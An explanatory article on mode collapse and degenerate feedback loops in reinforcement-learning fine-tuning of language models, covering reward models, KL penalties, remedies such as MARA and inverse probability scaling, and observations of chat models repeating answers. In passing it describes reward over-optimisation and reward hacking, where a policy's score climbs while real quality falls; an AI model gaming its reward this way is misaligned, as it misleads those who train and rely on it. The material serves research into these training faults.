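# Mode collapse and degenerate feedback loops in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

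## How reward training works and what can go wrong with it

Mode collapse and degenerate feedback loops are two faults that can appear when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, which means scoring the model's own answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. In mode collapse, the model keeps giving the same few answers even though others are as good or nearly as good. For example, a chatbot might tell everyone the same joke. In a degenerate feedback loop, the model's outputs change the scores or data used to train it later, so a fault grows from round to round. Such a loop can spread even a minor verbal habit, such as the repeated mentions of goblins in answers from OpenAI's models.

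The joke may be perfectly good, which is partly why the faults are easy to miss. The harm shows up across many answers. Developers often sample a hard problem many times and keep the best attempt, which gains them little if the attempts are all alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) identify this problem in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, along with the risk that creative writing and answers on contested values become uniform.

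### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y to any prompt x. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on keeping answers varied, writes this distribution as π(y | x). In reinforcement learning it is called the policy. The policy should put nearly all the probability on ways of saying Paris when the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", but spread it widely when the prompt is "Suggest a name for my cat".

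Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that may follow a question about France with questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of its InstructGPT models and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare outputs.

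Writing a good answer is slow, and judging one is usually quicker. OpenAI therefore had the contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. It then fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a language model with its last layer changed so that it puts out a single number r for a prompt and a response. The fitting assumes a simple link between scores and choices:

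P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that a person will prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a response that leads by one point, and 88% for one that leads by two. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model was learning from fairly noisy judgments.

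In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. If the policy is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it writes out its working and a final number, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. Lambert and his co-authors coined the name in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the algorithm, which is why the same faults can occur in both. Direct preference optimisation (DPO),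 another variant, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or sampling.

### Raising what beat the average

The rule at the centre of all this is the policy gradient. The policy samples a response, or rollout. The reward model or program scores it. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b, roughly the score the policy could expect on that prompt, and then shifts the model's parameters θ:

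change in θ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make response y more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The difference r − b is called the advantage. The update raises the response's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. A baseline that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the expected direction of the update, as Lambert shows, but it removes much of the noise.

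Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward to come. It also limits each update. PPO compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the slightly older policy that produced the batch, and the token stops contributing to the update once the ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1 in the desired direction. With a margin of 0.2, a token that started at 10% and earned a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability passes 12%. The probability can still rise further over later batches, because the older policy is refreshed as training goes on and the next batch can start from 12%.

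Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not need a second network to estimate the baseline. It samples a group of answers to the same question (DeepSeek used 64) and takes their average reward as the baseline. It then subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage. Suppose the group has eight answers, two correct with a reward of 1 and six wrong with a reward of 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token in a correct answer receives an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in a wrong answer about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

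### The leash to the starting model

Left to itself, this procedure will take the policy wherever the score is highest. Most RLHF recipes therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The quantity to maximise becomes

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

averaged over the policy's own responses. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and so the charge goes by the name of KL penalty. The coefficient β sets its weight. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used β = 0.05. At that setting, a response that has gone from 1% under the reference model to 50% under the policy pays about 0.2 points of reward.

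One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy from producing text that is unfamiliar to the reward model, which is the reason OpenAI gave in the InstructGPT paper. The other is to preserve variety. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, describes the KL term as an entropy bonus that discourages the policy from collapsing to a single mode. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) shows this by splitting the logarithm in the formula into a part that rewards text likely under the reference model and a part that rewards text unlikely under the policy itself.

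The penalty does not necessarily preserve variety. It is large when the policy favours text to which the reference model gives almost no probability, but small when the policy stops producing some of what the reference model would have written. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy drops one of them, the penalty at β = 0.05 is under 0.04 points. The penalty also changes which distribution is optimal, and that distribution need not be even.

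Many recipes for training reasoning now omit the KL penalty, which Lambert reports as a general trend. Olmo 3, the openly documented model family that Karouzos and colleagues studied, had no KL penalty in its reinforcement-learning stage. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a small Gemma model to turn questions into database queries, compares runs with and without the penalty. Without it, the policy's entropy (a measure of spread, explained below) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and stayed low. A second run began with β at 0.005, cut it to 0.001 at step 40 and removed it at step 80. Its entropy fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept improving well after the first run's had levelled off. This is one model on one task, but it suggests that even a very weak penalty early in training can matter.

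### Measuring spread and measuring reach

Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −p · log₂ p, in bits. Four answers at 25% each give 2 bits. If one answer has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If one answer is certain, the entropy is zero. Entropy collapse is a fast fall in entropy towards zero during training.

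In training logs, "entropy" usually has a narrower meaning. There are far too many possible responses to compute the entropy over all of them, so developers average the entropy of the next-token choice along the sampled text, commonly with natural logarithms (the 2 bits above become 1.39). *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, warns that this average differs from the entropy over responses and from the entropy over final answers, and that none of the three measures whether the likely responses are correct. A model can be sure of a wrong answer, and it can also word one idea in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues found the latter in story writing, where one version of Olmo 3 rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a score for varied wording after training but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on a score for varied meaning.

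For problems with checkable answers, a second measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@8 of 0.5, since more attempts add nothing. A model that solves every problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of only 0.3, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. A developer who looks only at pass@1 will prefer the first model, even though the second solves far more of the problems when given eight attempts.

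In real models, accuracy per attempt can differ widely from the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model got 56% right per attempt and the fully trained reasoning version got 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every version that Karouzos and colleagues tested, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97%. On these easy problems, training mostly made the model reliable at what it could already do sometimes. Because pass@k only counts problems solved, a model that has lost nine of its ten ways to solve a problem keeps a perfect score on it as long as the tenth works.

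### Why the training is circular

In supervised fine-tuning the examples are fixed, so if one response in a hundred uses an unusual method, the model sees that method at the same rate throughout training. In reward training the policy generates its own examples, so the rate can change as the policy does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, explains that reinforcing successes concentrates the policy's distribution. A more concentrated policy explores less and finds fewer new successes, so the next round reinforces a narrower set of behaviours and entropy falls again.

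The scorer can reward a correct method only if it appears in a sampled answer. Suppose the method has a 1% chance of appearing in any one answer. The chance that it appears at least once is 47% in a group of 64 samples and 8% in a group of eight. If its chance per answer drops to 0.1%, about 94% of groups of 64 will not contain it.

Even averaged over many samples, training favors a common correct method over a rare one. For a policy that picks from a list of answers, the expected policy gradient on each answer's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) equals the answer's probability times its advantage. If two answers are equally correct but one has a probability of 50% and the other 1%, the gradient is fifty times larger for the common answer. Both may become more likely at the expense of wrong answers, but the ratio between them grows even though they earn the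 same reward.

### The two faults and their neighbours

Mode collapse here means that the policy concentrates on a few responses even though others are as good or nearly as good. Definitions in the literature vary slightly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes policies concentrating on a single solution, while *Forty Shades of Blue* describes a small set of high-reward responses crowding out equally valid ones. Concentration is only a problem when such alternatives exist, since a policy that always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has lost nothing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of measurement failures in AI systems, warns that reward improves during mode collapse and that no metric that grades one output at a time can detect the loss of variety, because each output is good on what the metric measures.

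The term "degenerate feedback loop" comes from research on recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people on shopping and streaming sites. These systems learn from clicks on items they selected, so exposure strengthens a user's interest, which leads to more exposure. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) describes the result as users seeing only a small part of what is available. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models a user's interest as a quantity that changes with each recommendation, and calls the system degenerate when that quantity goes to an extreme. In that analysis, a perfectly accurate recommender often degenerates quickly, and the best remedies are constant random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items. For language models, a degenerate feedback loop is any cycle in which a model's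 outputs change its later training signal or data so that a fault grows. The outputs may have this effect through the next batch of rollouts, users' approval, or text that a later model learns from.

Mode collapse and degenerate feedback loops overlap, but either can occur without the other. The entropy spiral is a loop that narrows a model's output, but a loop can also amplify flattery or a favourite word while answers stay varied in other respects. Collapse can happen without a loop. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues traced most of the loss of variety to SFT on text from just two other models. That stage removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, and the reinforcement-learning stage restored about 4%. Versions that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. That average covers fifteen tasks, including some that the rewards did not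 cover, such as story writing, so it does not rule out reward training as a cause of collapse. The results do show, however, that a narrow model is not proof of a faulty reward.

Model collapse is different from mode collapse, despite the similar name. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that indiscriminate training on model-generated content makes the tails of the original distribution, its rare content, disappear. Each model learns from a sample of its predecessor's output, so it loses whatever that sample misses. This feedback loop runs through the training data and requires no reward or preference for one output over another.

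Reward over-optimisation occurs because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. According to Lambert, the training score usually keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. Pan and colleagues point to one cause, which is that as the policy changes, its text becomes less like the text the reward model was trained on. Over-optimisation can occur without mode collapse, since the policy's bad answers can be quite varied. Mode collapse can also occur when the score is accurate. Even a flawless mathematics checker gives the thousandth copy of one proof the same score as the first appearance of another, so it does not reward variety.

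Some narrowing is intended. A model that stops giving wrong answers produces less varied output, and that loss of variety is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues separated it from the loss of variety among correct answers by measuring variety first among all 16 answers to a prompt and then among only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions about form, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the figure was 38%, and the rest of the loss came from the model making fewer errors.

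## What the training objective asks for when several answers are equally good

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that mode collapse can occur even when training works perfectly. Under settings that developers commonly use, the policy with the highest possible score often lacks variety. Other explanations of mode collapse often point to problems during training, such as too little exploration or a run that goes on for too long.

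### The best possible policy

The quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the reward R(y) minus β · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]. (The prompt x is the same throughout, so the formulas can leave it out.) Since R(y) equals β · log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

objective = −β · average of log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β))]

The lower half of that fraction does not sum to 1 over all responses, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into one. Call this distribution π*. The objective then becomes

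objective = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best possible policy is therefore π* itself:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

This result was already well known. GX-Chen and colleagues use it to compare two answers, A and B, in which case Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

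If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and only the reference model's ratio remains. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and the reference model gives A a probability of 45%, B 5%, and wrong answers the other 50%.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | Wrong answers | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 5% | 50% | 9:1 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 65.8% | 7.3% | 26.9% | 9:1 |
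| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 79.3% | 8.8% | 11.9% | 9:1 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.005% | 9:1 |

Lowering β removes the wrong answers but does not change B's probability relative to A's. No value of β makes the optimal policy favour neglected solutions, so the optimum gives a developer no reason to expect that loosening the penalty will help the policy discover them.

The ratio can be much larger than 9:1 for whole responses, because small differences per token multiply over a long text. If two proofs are each 400 tokens long and one is on average 2% more likely per token, the reference model gives it more than 2,700 times the probability of the other. This difference may come from a habit of wording or, in a chat model, from raters' preference for familiar text, and have nothing to do with the mathematics.

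When rewards are equal, though, the optimum keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, including any imbalance. If a policy ends up giving only A, something else must have contributed.

### When one answer scores slightly higher

Even a small difference in reward can make the optimal policy strongly favor one answer. With β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, so two answers that start out equally likely end up at 99.3% and 0.7%. In the reward-model formula used for RLHF, the same gap means that people would prefer the higher-reward answer only about 51% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

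A reward gap can also favour the rarer answer. If B scores 0.05 more than A in the 9:1 example, B leads by about 16:1 at β = 0.01, while A still leads by about 3:1 at β = 0.05. The two are equally likely only when the reward gap equals β times the difference in log reference probability, which here means β ≈ 0.023. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two reward peaks, of 0.75 and 1.0. They calculated that the preference should switch at β ≈ 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. In general, β determines whether the policy favours familiar answers or higher-scoring ones. One value can balance a given pair, but there is no reason to expect it to balance a third answer as well.

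An entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability across answers, helps with the first problem. If its coefficient is η, the optimum becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β + η)) · exp(R(y)/(β + η)). When η = β, the 9:1 ratio shrinks to 3:1. But the bonus also flattens the distribution over bad answers and reduces the reward's influence. If β + η is small, the optimum is still exponentially sensitive to reward gaps.

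### Nonzero is not substantial

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It trains two models against each other: a generator that inserts errors into correct reasoning steps, and a process reward model that grades solutions step by step and learns to detect those errors. Mode collapse would limit the grader's training to a few kinds of error. Both models therefore train with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, and an appendix proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse.

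In the proof, the optimal probability of an answer is its reference probability times an exponential, divided by a positive constant. An exponential is always positive, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. The generator therefore "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution," according to a corollary titled "Avoidance of Mode Collapse."

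The theorem is correct, but it puts no useful lower limit on the probability of each good answer, which is what variety depends on. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 0.001 the lower-scoring one keeps a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is nonzero but too small for the answer ever to be sampled. A language model also computes its probabilities with a softmax, a function that gives every token a positive value with or without a penalty. A model that tells the same joke in every conversation therefore still has full support, meaning that every other joke has a nonzero probability. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring actions as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

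### Would a different penalty help?

The usual penalty is a reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's own responses. The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses, so it becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to responses the reference model often produces. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. On this basis, *Beyond Mode Collapse* and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL.

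GX-Chen and colleagues object that the textbook contrast assumes a model too simple to fit its target. Fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, and reverse KL picks one peak while forward KL stretches across both. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence, so the shape of the target matters more. For the forward penalty, the target is

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

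where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. If A and B have equal rewards, their denominators are equal and the ratio is once again 9:1. Unequal rewards do have a gentler effect. With two equally likely answers, a gap of 0.05 and β = 0.01, the forward optimum gives 91% and 9%, compared with 99.3% and 0.7% for reverse KL. At β = 0.001 it gives 99% and 1%. Forward KL softens the concentration without removing it.

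The textbook account is more accurate when the network cannot reach the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, as β shrinks, any gain in the share of valid answers eventually outweighs any difference in closeness to the base model. Suppose half the base model's answers are valid, and one valid answer has a probability of 1%. A policy that always gives that answer has perfect accuracy and a KL divergence of 4.6. A varied policy that keeps the base model's relative probabilities among valid answers, but gives an invalid answer 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of about 0.64. At β = 0.01 the varied policy scores higher, by 0.984 to 0.954, but at β = 0.001 the one-answer policy does, by 0.995 to 0.989. A varied policy that never erred would score higher than both, but training may be unable to produce one. The paper presents the link between small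 β and collapse as a qualitative prediction.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both divergences during real training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems peaked. They then made that checkpoint the new reference model and continued training from it with different values of β. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 delayed the fall in accuracy but didn't prevent it. With β = 1, accuracy neither fell nor improved. After 100 further steps, stronger penalties had cut the reverse divergence drastically but the forward divergence much less.

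The reverse and forward divergences can differ widely, as in the earlier case of a policy that drops one of two equally likely answers. When the policy gives the answers 99.9% and 0.1% of the time, the reverse divergence is 0.69 and the forward divergence is 2.8. If the second answer drops to 0.0001%, the reverse divergence barely changes, while the forward divergence rises to 6.2. The measurements by Huang and colleagues fit a policy that stays within its original range of answers but stops giving some of them. They don't establish that losing those answers caused the fall in accuracy, since the team did not count distinct solutions in this experiment.

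### Training without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, π* no longer describes where training ends up. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the plain objective, the average reward. Their model policy picks from a list of outcomes and follows the exact gradient described earlier (probability times advantage for each logit), with no sampling noise. This gives

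rate of change of log (p_A / p_B) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a its advantage. In the example with A at 45%, B at 5% and wrong answers at 50%, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The log-ratio of A to B grows at 0.225 − 0.025 = 0.2 per unit of training time, although the rewards are equal. Integrating the equation shows the odds of A to B rising from 9:1 to about 80:1 by the time wrong answers have shrunk to 1%. By then B has fallen from 5% to about 1.2%, even though it received full reward every time it was sampled. With a KL penalty, the optimum would have kept the odds at 9:1.

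The paper's abstract simplifies the theorem when it says that the log-ratio changes linearly with the reward difference, so that the ratio itself grows exponentially. In the theorem, the rate also depends on the current probabilities, and the log-ratio drifts linearly in time only while those probabilities and the advantages stay roughly constant. When rewards are equal, the drift slows as errors disappear, because a correct answer then has almost no advantage over the average.

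Sinha and colleagues also state that their equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding either one changes the objective, so the proof does not cover those cases. Their discussion section makes the more defensible claim that penalties counteract the drift and reduce it. When β is very small, the penalty is weak, which may be why a run can move far from its theoretical optimum. Sampling noise, which the analysis leaves out, can also push a balanced policy toward one answer.

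### Raising the reward of rare good answers

If the target is too narrow, one remedy is to write down a better target and work backwards to the reward that produces it. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They want every answer whose reward reaches a threshold τ to have the same probability at the optimum. Among the sampled answers that reach τ, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability and calls it the anchor, z. For another good answer y to match it, y needs an adjusted reward R̄(y) that satisfies

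π_ref(y) · exp(R̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the adjusted reward:

R̄(y) = R(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. Substituting R̄ into the formula for π* gives every good answer the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β), so the optimal policy gives them equal probability. In the 9:1 example at β = 0.01, the anchor A keeps its reward of 1 and B's reward rises to 1.022, a small increase that changes the target ratio from 9:1 to 1:1.

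MARA takes two lines of pseudocode and needs no model to judge whether answers differ. It does need the reference model's probabilities and a KL penalty with β above zero, because the bonus vanishes without one. MARA also erases reward differences above the threshold τ, so the developer must choose τ carefully. A constant works when the range of the reward is known. For the chat experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues set τ at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards.

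In their simplest language-model test, they asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave one point for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, mostly 1, which the base model already favoured. Many runs with MARA produced the two numbers almost equally often and got the format right as reliably as the ordinary runs. The MARA result fits the theory well. The ordinary runs collapsed further than would be expected from equal rewards alone, unless the base model's preference for 1 was already extreme. The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe, or sampling noise, therefore probably contributed.

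The results for open-ended chat are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts with a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. The estimated number of distinct answers was 4.01 for the base model and 3.88 for RLOO, an ordinary policy-gradient method. MARA scored 4.14 with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the forward version's gain over RLOO is reasonably clear. Both MARA versions also scored higher than RLOO on a separate reward model, at 1.45 and 1.60 against 1.28. However, every trained version, including both with MARA, had less variety of meaning than the base model, scoring between 0.186 and 0.193 against 0.220.

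In the chemistry experiments, a model writes molecules as strings of text. The reward combines predicted binding to a protein, general suitability as a drug and whether the molecule can be synthesised. The task is to find many different high-scoring molecules within 10,000 evaluations. In the main comparison, MARA found 6,834 molecules scoring above 0.80, 4% more than the 6,569 found by the standard algorithm, REINVENT. Above 0.85 it found 1,796 against 1,614, an 11% gain that is small compared with the variation between runs. REINVENT found more structurally separate groups of molecules above 0.80, 67 against 59. With a different setting of its coefficient sigma, REINVENT also found slightly more molecules above 0.85 than MARA did. MARA seems to be a modest improvement in this domain that depends on tuning.

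### Dividing by how often an answer appears

Sinha and colleagues change the reward in a different way, which they call inverse probability scaling. They divide an outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the factor p in the equation for the drift. Each logit then changes at the rate

r_i − p_i · (sum of all outcomes' rewards)

The policy stops changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two correct answers each end at 50%, whatever their starting probabilities. Answers with rewards of 1 and 0.95 end at 51% and 49%, whereas the KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.01 would give 99.3% and 0.7%.

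In practice, the algorithm estimates probabilities from the group of answers that GRPO already samples. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are A, three are B and one is wrong. Each A gets a reward of 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B gets 1/0.1875 = 5.33, so the rewards for each of these two outcomes total 16. The group's average reward is 2, so A now has a negative advantage even though it is correct. The update lowers A's probability and raises B's.

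Sinha and colleagues tested the scaled version with Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid solutions each, and measured the share of all valid solutions that repeated sampling recovered. Recovery rose from 16% with ordinary GRPO to 44% with the scaled version on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on block structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the lower limit on the estimated probability.

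The molecule results also favour scaling, but the baseline results are odd. On a task restricted to one family of reactions, REINVENT found an average of one molecule above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations, while the scaled version found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues reported 5,433 for REINVENT on a task of the same name, but with 10,000 evaluations, a different target protein and another way of combining the scores. The comparison within each paper is still informative, but the size of the advantage evidently depends on the set-up.

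Scaling requires a program that can tell when two responses count as the same outcome, which is easy for molecules but hard for essays. On a mathematics problem with one final answer, every correct method leads to the same outcome, so counting final answers does nothing to protect a rare method. MARA's target gives equally rewarded routes equal probability, so it favours outcomes that can be reached in more ways. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by seven. MARA's target would favour the first goal by five to one. Their method balanced the goals, though the policy still settled on a few routes to each. Scaling also doesn't work directly with PPO, because PPO uses a learned baseline.

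### Keeping old solutions and matching whole distributions

Other remedies leave the reward unchanged. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the common finding that pass@k falls while accuracy per attempt rises, and proposes dividing the training questions into two sets. The policy explores freely on one set. On the other, a penalty based on forward KL or the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence keeps it close to what the reference model could already do. This partly avoids the objection to forward KL, because the reward and the penalty no longer conflict on the same questions. However, *SAGE* (2026) reviews methods that loosen or replace the usual penalty and concludes that they can improve pass@k but often make training unstable, leading to reward hacking or lower accuracy per attempt.

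Huang and colleagues' method, ARMOR, retains old solutions by adding one correct answer from the reference model to each group in the training batch. It also optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference model, which permits larger updates on tokens to which the reference model assigns high probability. Continued training with ARMOR raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 40.6% to 45.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B. Pass@16 rose by less than two points for both, so most of the benefit was in reliability. Finding the correct reference answers raises the compute used for sampling to about 125% of the original.

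*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a term to GRPO's loss that penalises the squared difference between two distributions over the sampled group. The first gives each answer a share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's reward and α sets how sharply the shares follow the rewards. The second is based on the policy's probability for each answer, corrected for length. The method uses the squared difference instead of forward KL, the more natural measure, because the gradient of forward KL can explode when the policy gives a sampled answer almost no probability. On hard combinatorial problems such as route planning, the method reached 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO, and it gained 2.0% on mathematics. Because the term compares only sampled answers, it can't bring back a solution that the policy has stopped producing.

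*FlowRL* (2025) tries to match the full distribution of rewards and reports average gains on mathematics of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO. *Beyond Mode Collapse* points out that FlowRL still minimises a reverse KL divergence, and tests by the developers of rival methods are less favourable. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, FlowRL collapsed onto one of four equally good regions of a grid, and on HypoSpace it recovered fewer solutions than plain GRPO in two of the three tasks. Better accuracy on mathematics problems that have a single correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that a method preserves alternatives.

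## Chat models and image generators that keep giving the same answer

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model then offered to developers, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The model strongly favoured 97. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus compared this with davinci, an OpenAI base model, which spread its probability fairly evenly and only slightly favoured 42. When janus reworded the request, text-davinci-002's top answer was still usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of anywhere from 10% to 70%. Prompts about rolling a fair die also produced uneven probabilities. The probabilities were fairly even only when the prompt imitated a Python session in which a program appeared to draw the numbers.

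Ordinary questions had the same effect. When asked "are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that there was no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. It assigned many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99%. When janus rewrote the middle of the reply, the model often returned to the same closing sentence.

One possible remedy is to increase the sampling temperature T, which raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Janus found that a temperature of 1.4 changed little and that 1.9 soon produced incoherent text. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely in general, and most of them are nonsensical. Suppose one sensible token has nearly all the probability and 50,000 nonsensical ones have a billionth each, or 0.005% in total. At a temperature of 1.4, the nonsensical tokens get about 2% of the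 probability, and at 1.9 they get 48%.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had used a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI added that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models.

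So imitation can also collapse a model, but this kind of imitation is similar to reward training. Keeping the top-rated outputs and discarding the rest amounts to a reward of 1 or 0, and training on the kept outputs makes them more likely, much as a policy-gradient step would. The earlier models may also have had collapsed answers, perhaps from RLHF, which text-davinci-002 then copied. The correction removes the best-known evidence that RLHF causes collapse, but RLHF could still be a cause.

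A follow-up post in 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two trained models. But a commenter who had written Japanese verse with both trained models reported that text-davinci-002 readily varied its topics and forms, while text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment. Both observations can be correct, because the post measured the entropy of a single number, and a model can have many plausible options for each word yet still end every poem the same way.

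### What each stage of training removes

Kirk and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in 2023. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries per post from each version for 500 posts. They scored each set of 16 on the share of distinct word sequences, the similarity of meaning between summaries, and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another. RLHF greatly reduced variety on the first two measures and made no meaningful difference on the third.

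They also took one summary from each of the 500 posts and measured variety across that collection. The RLHF version was again less varied on some measures, but the difference was much smaller. Its summaries of unrelated posts had become slightly more alike, which suggests that it tends towards a single style across prompts as well as a single answer to each one.

To separate the effect of the reward model from that of training, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries for each post from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, without updating any weights. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT output on the first two measures, so selection by this reward model was not enough to produce the house style.

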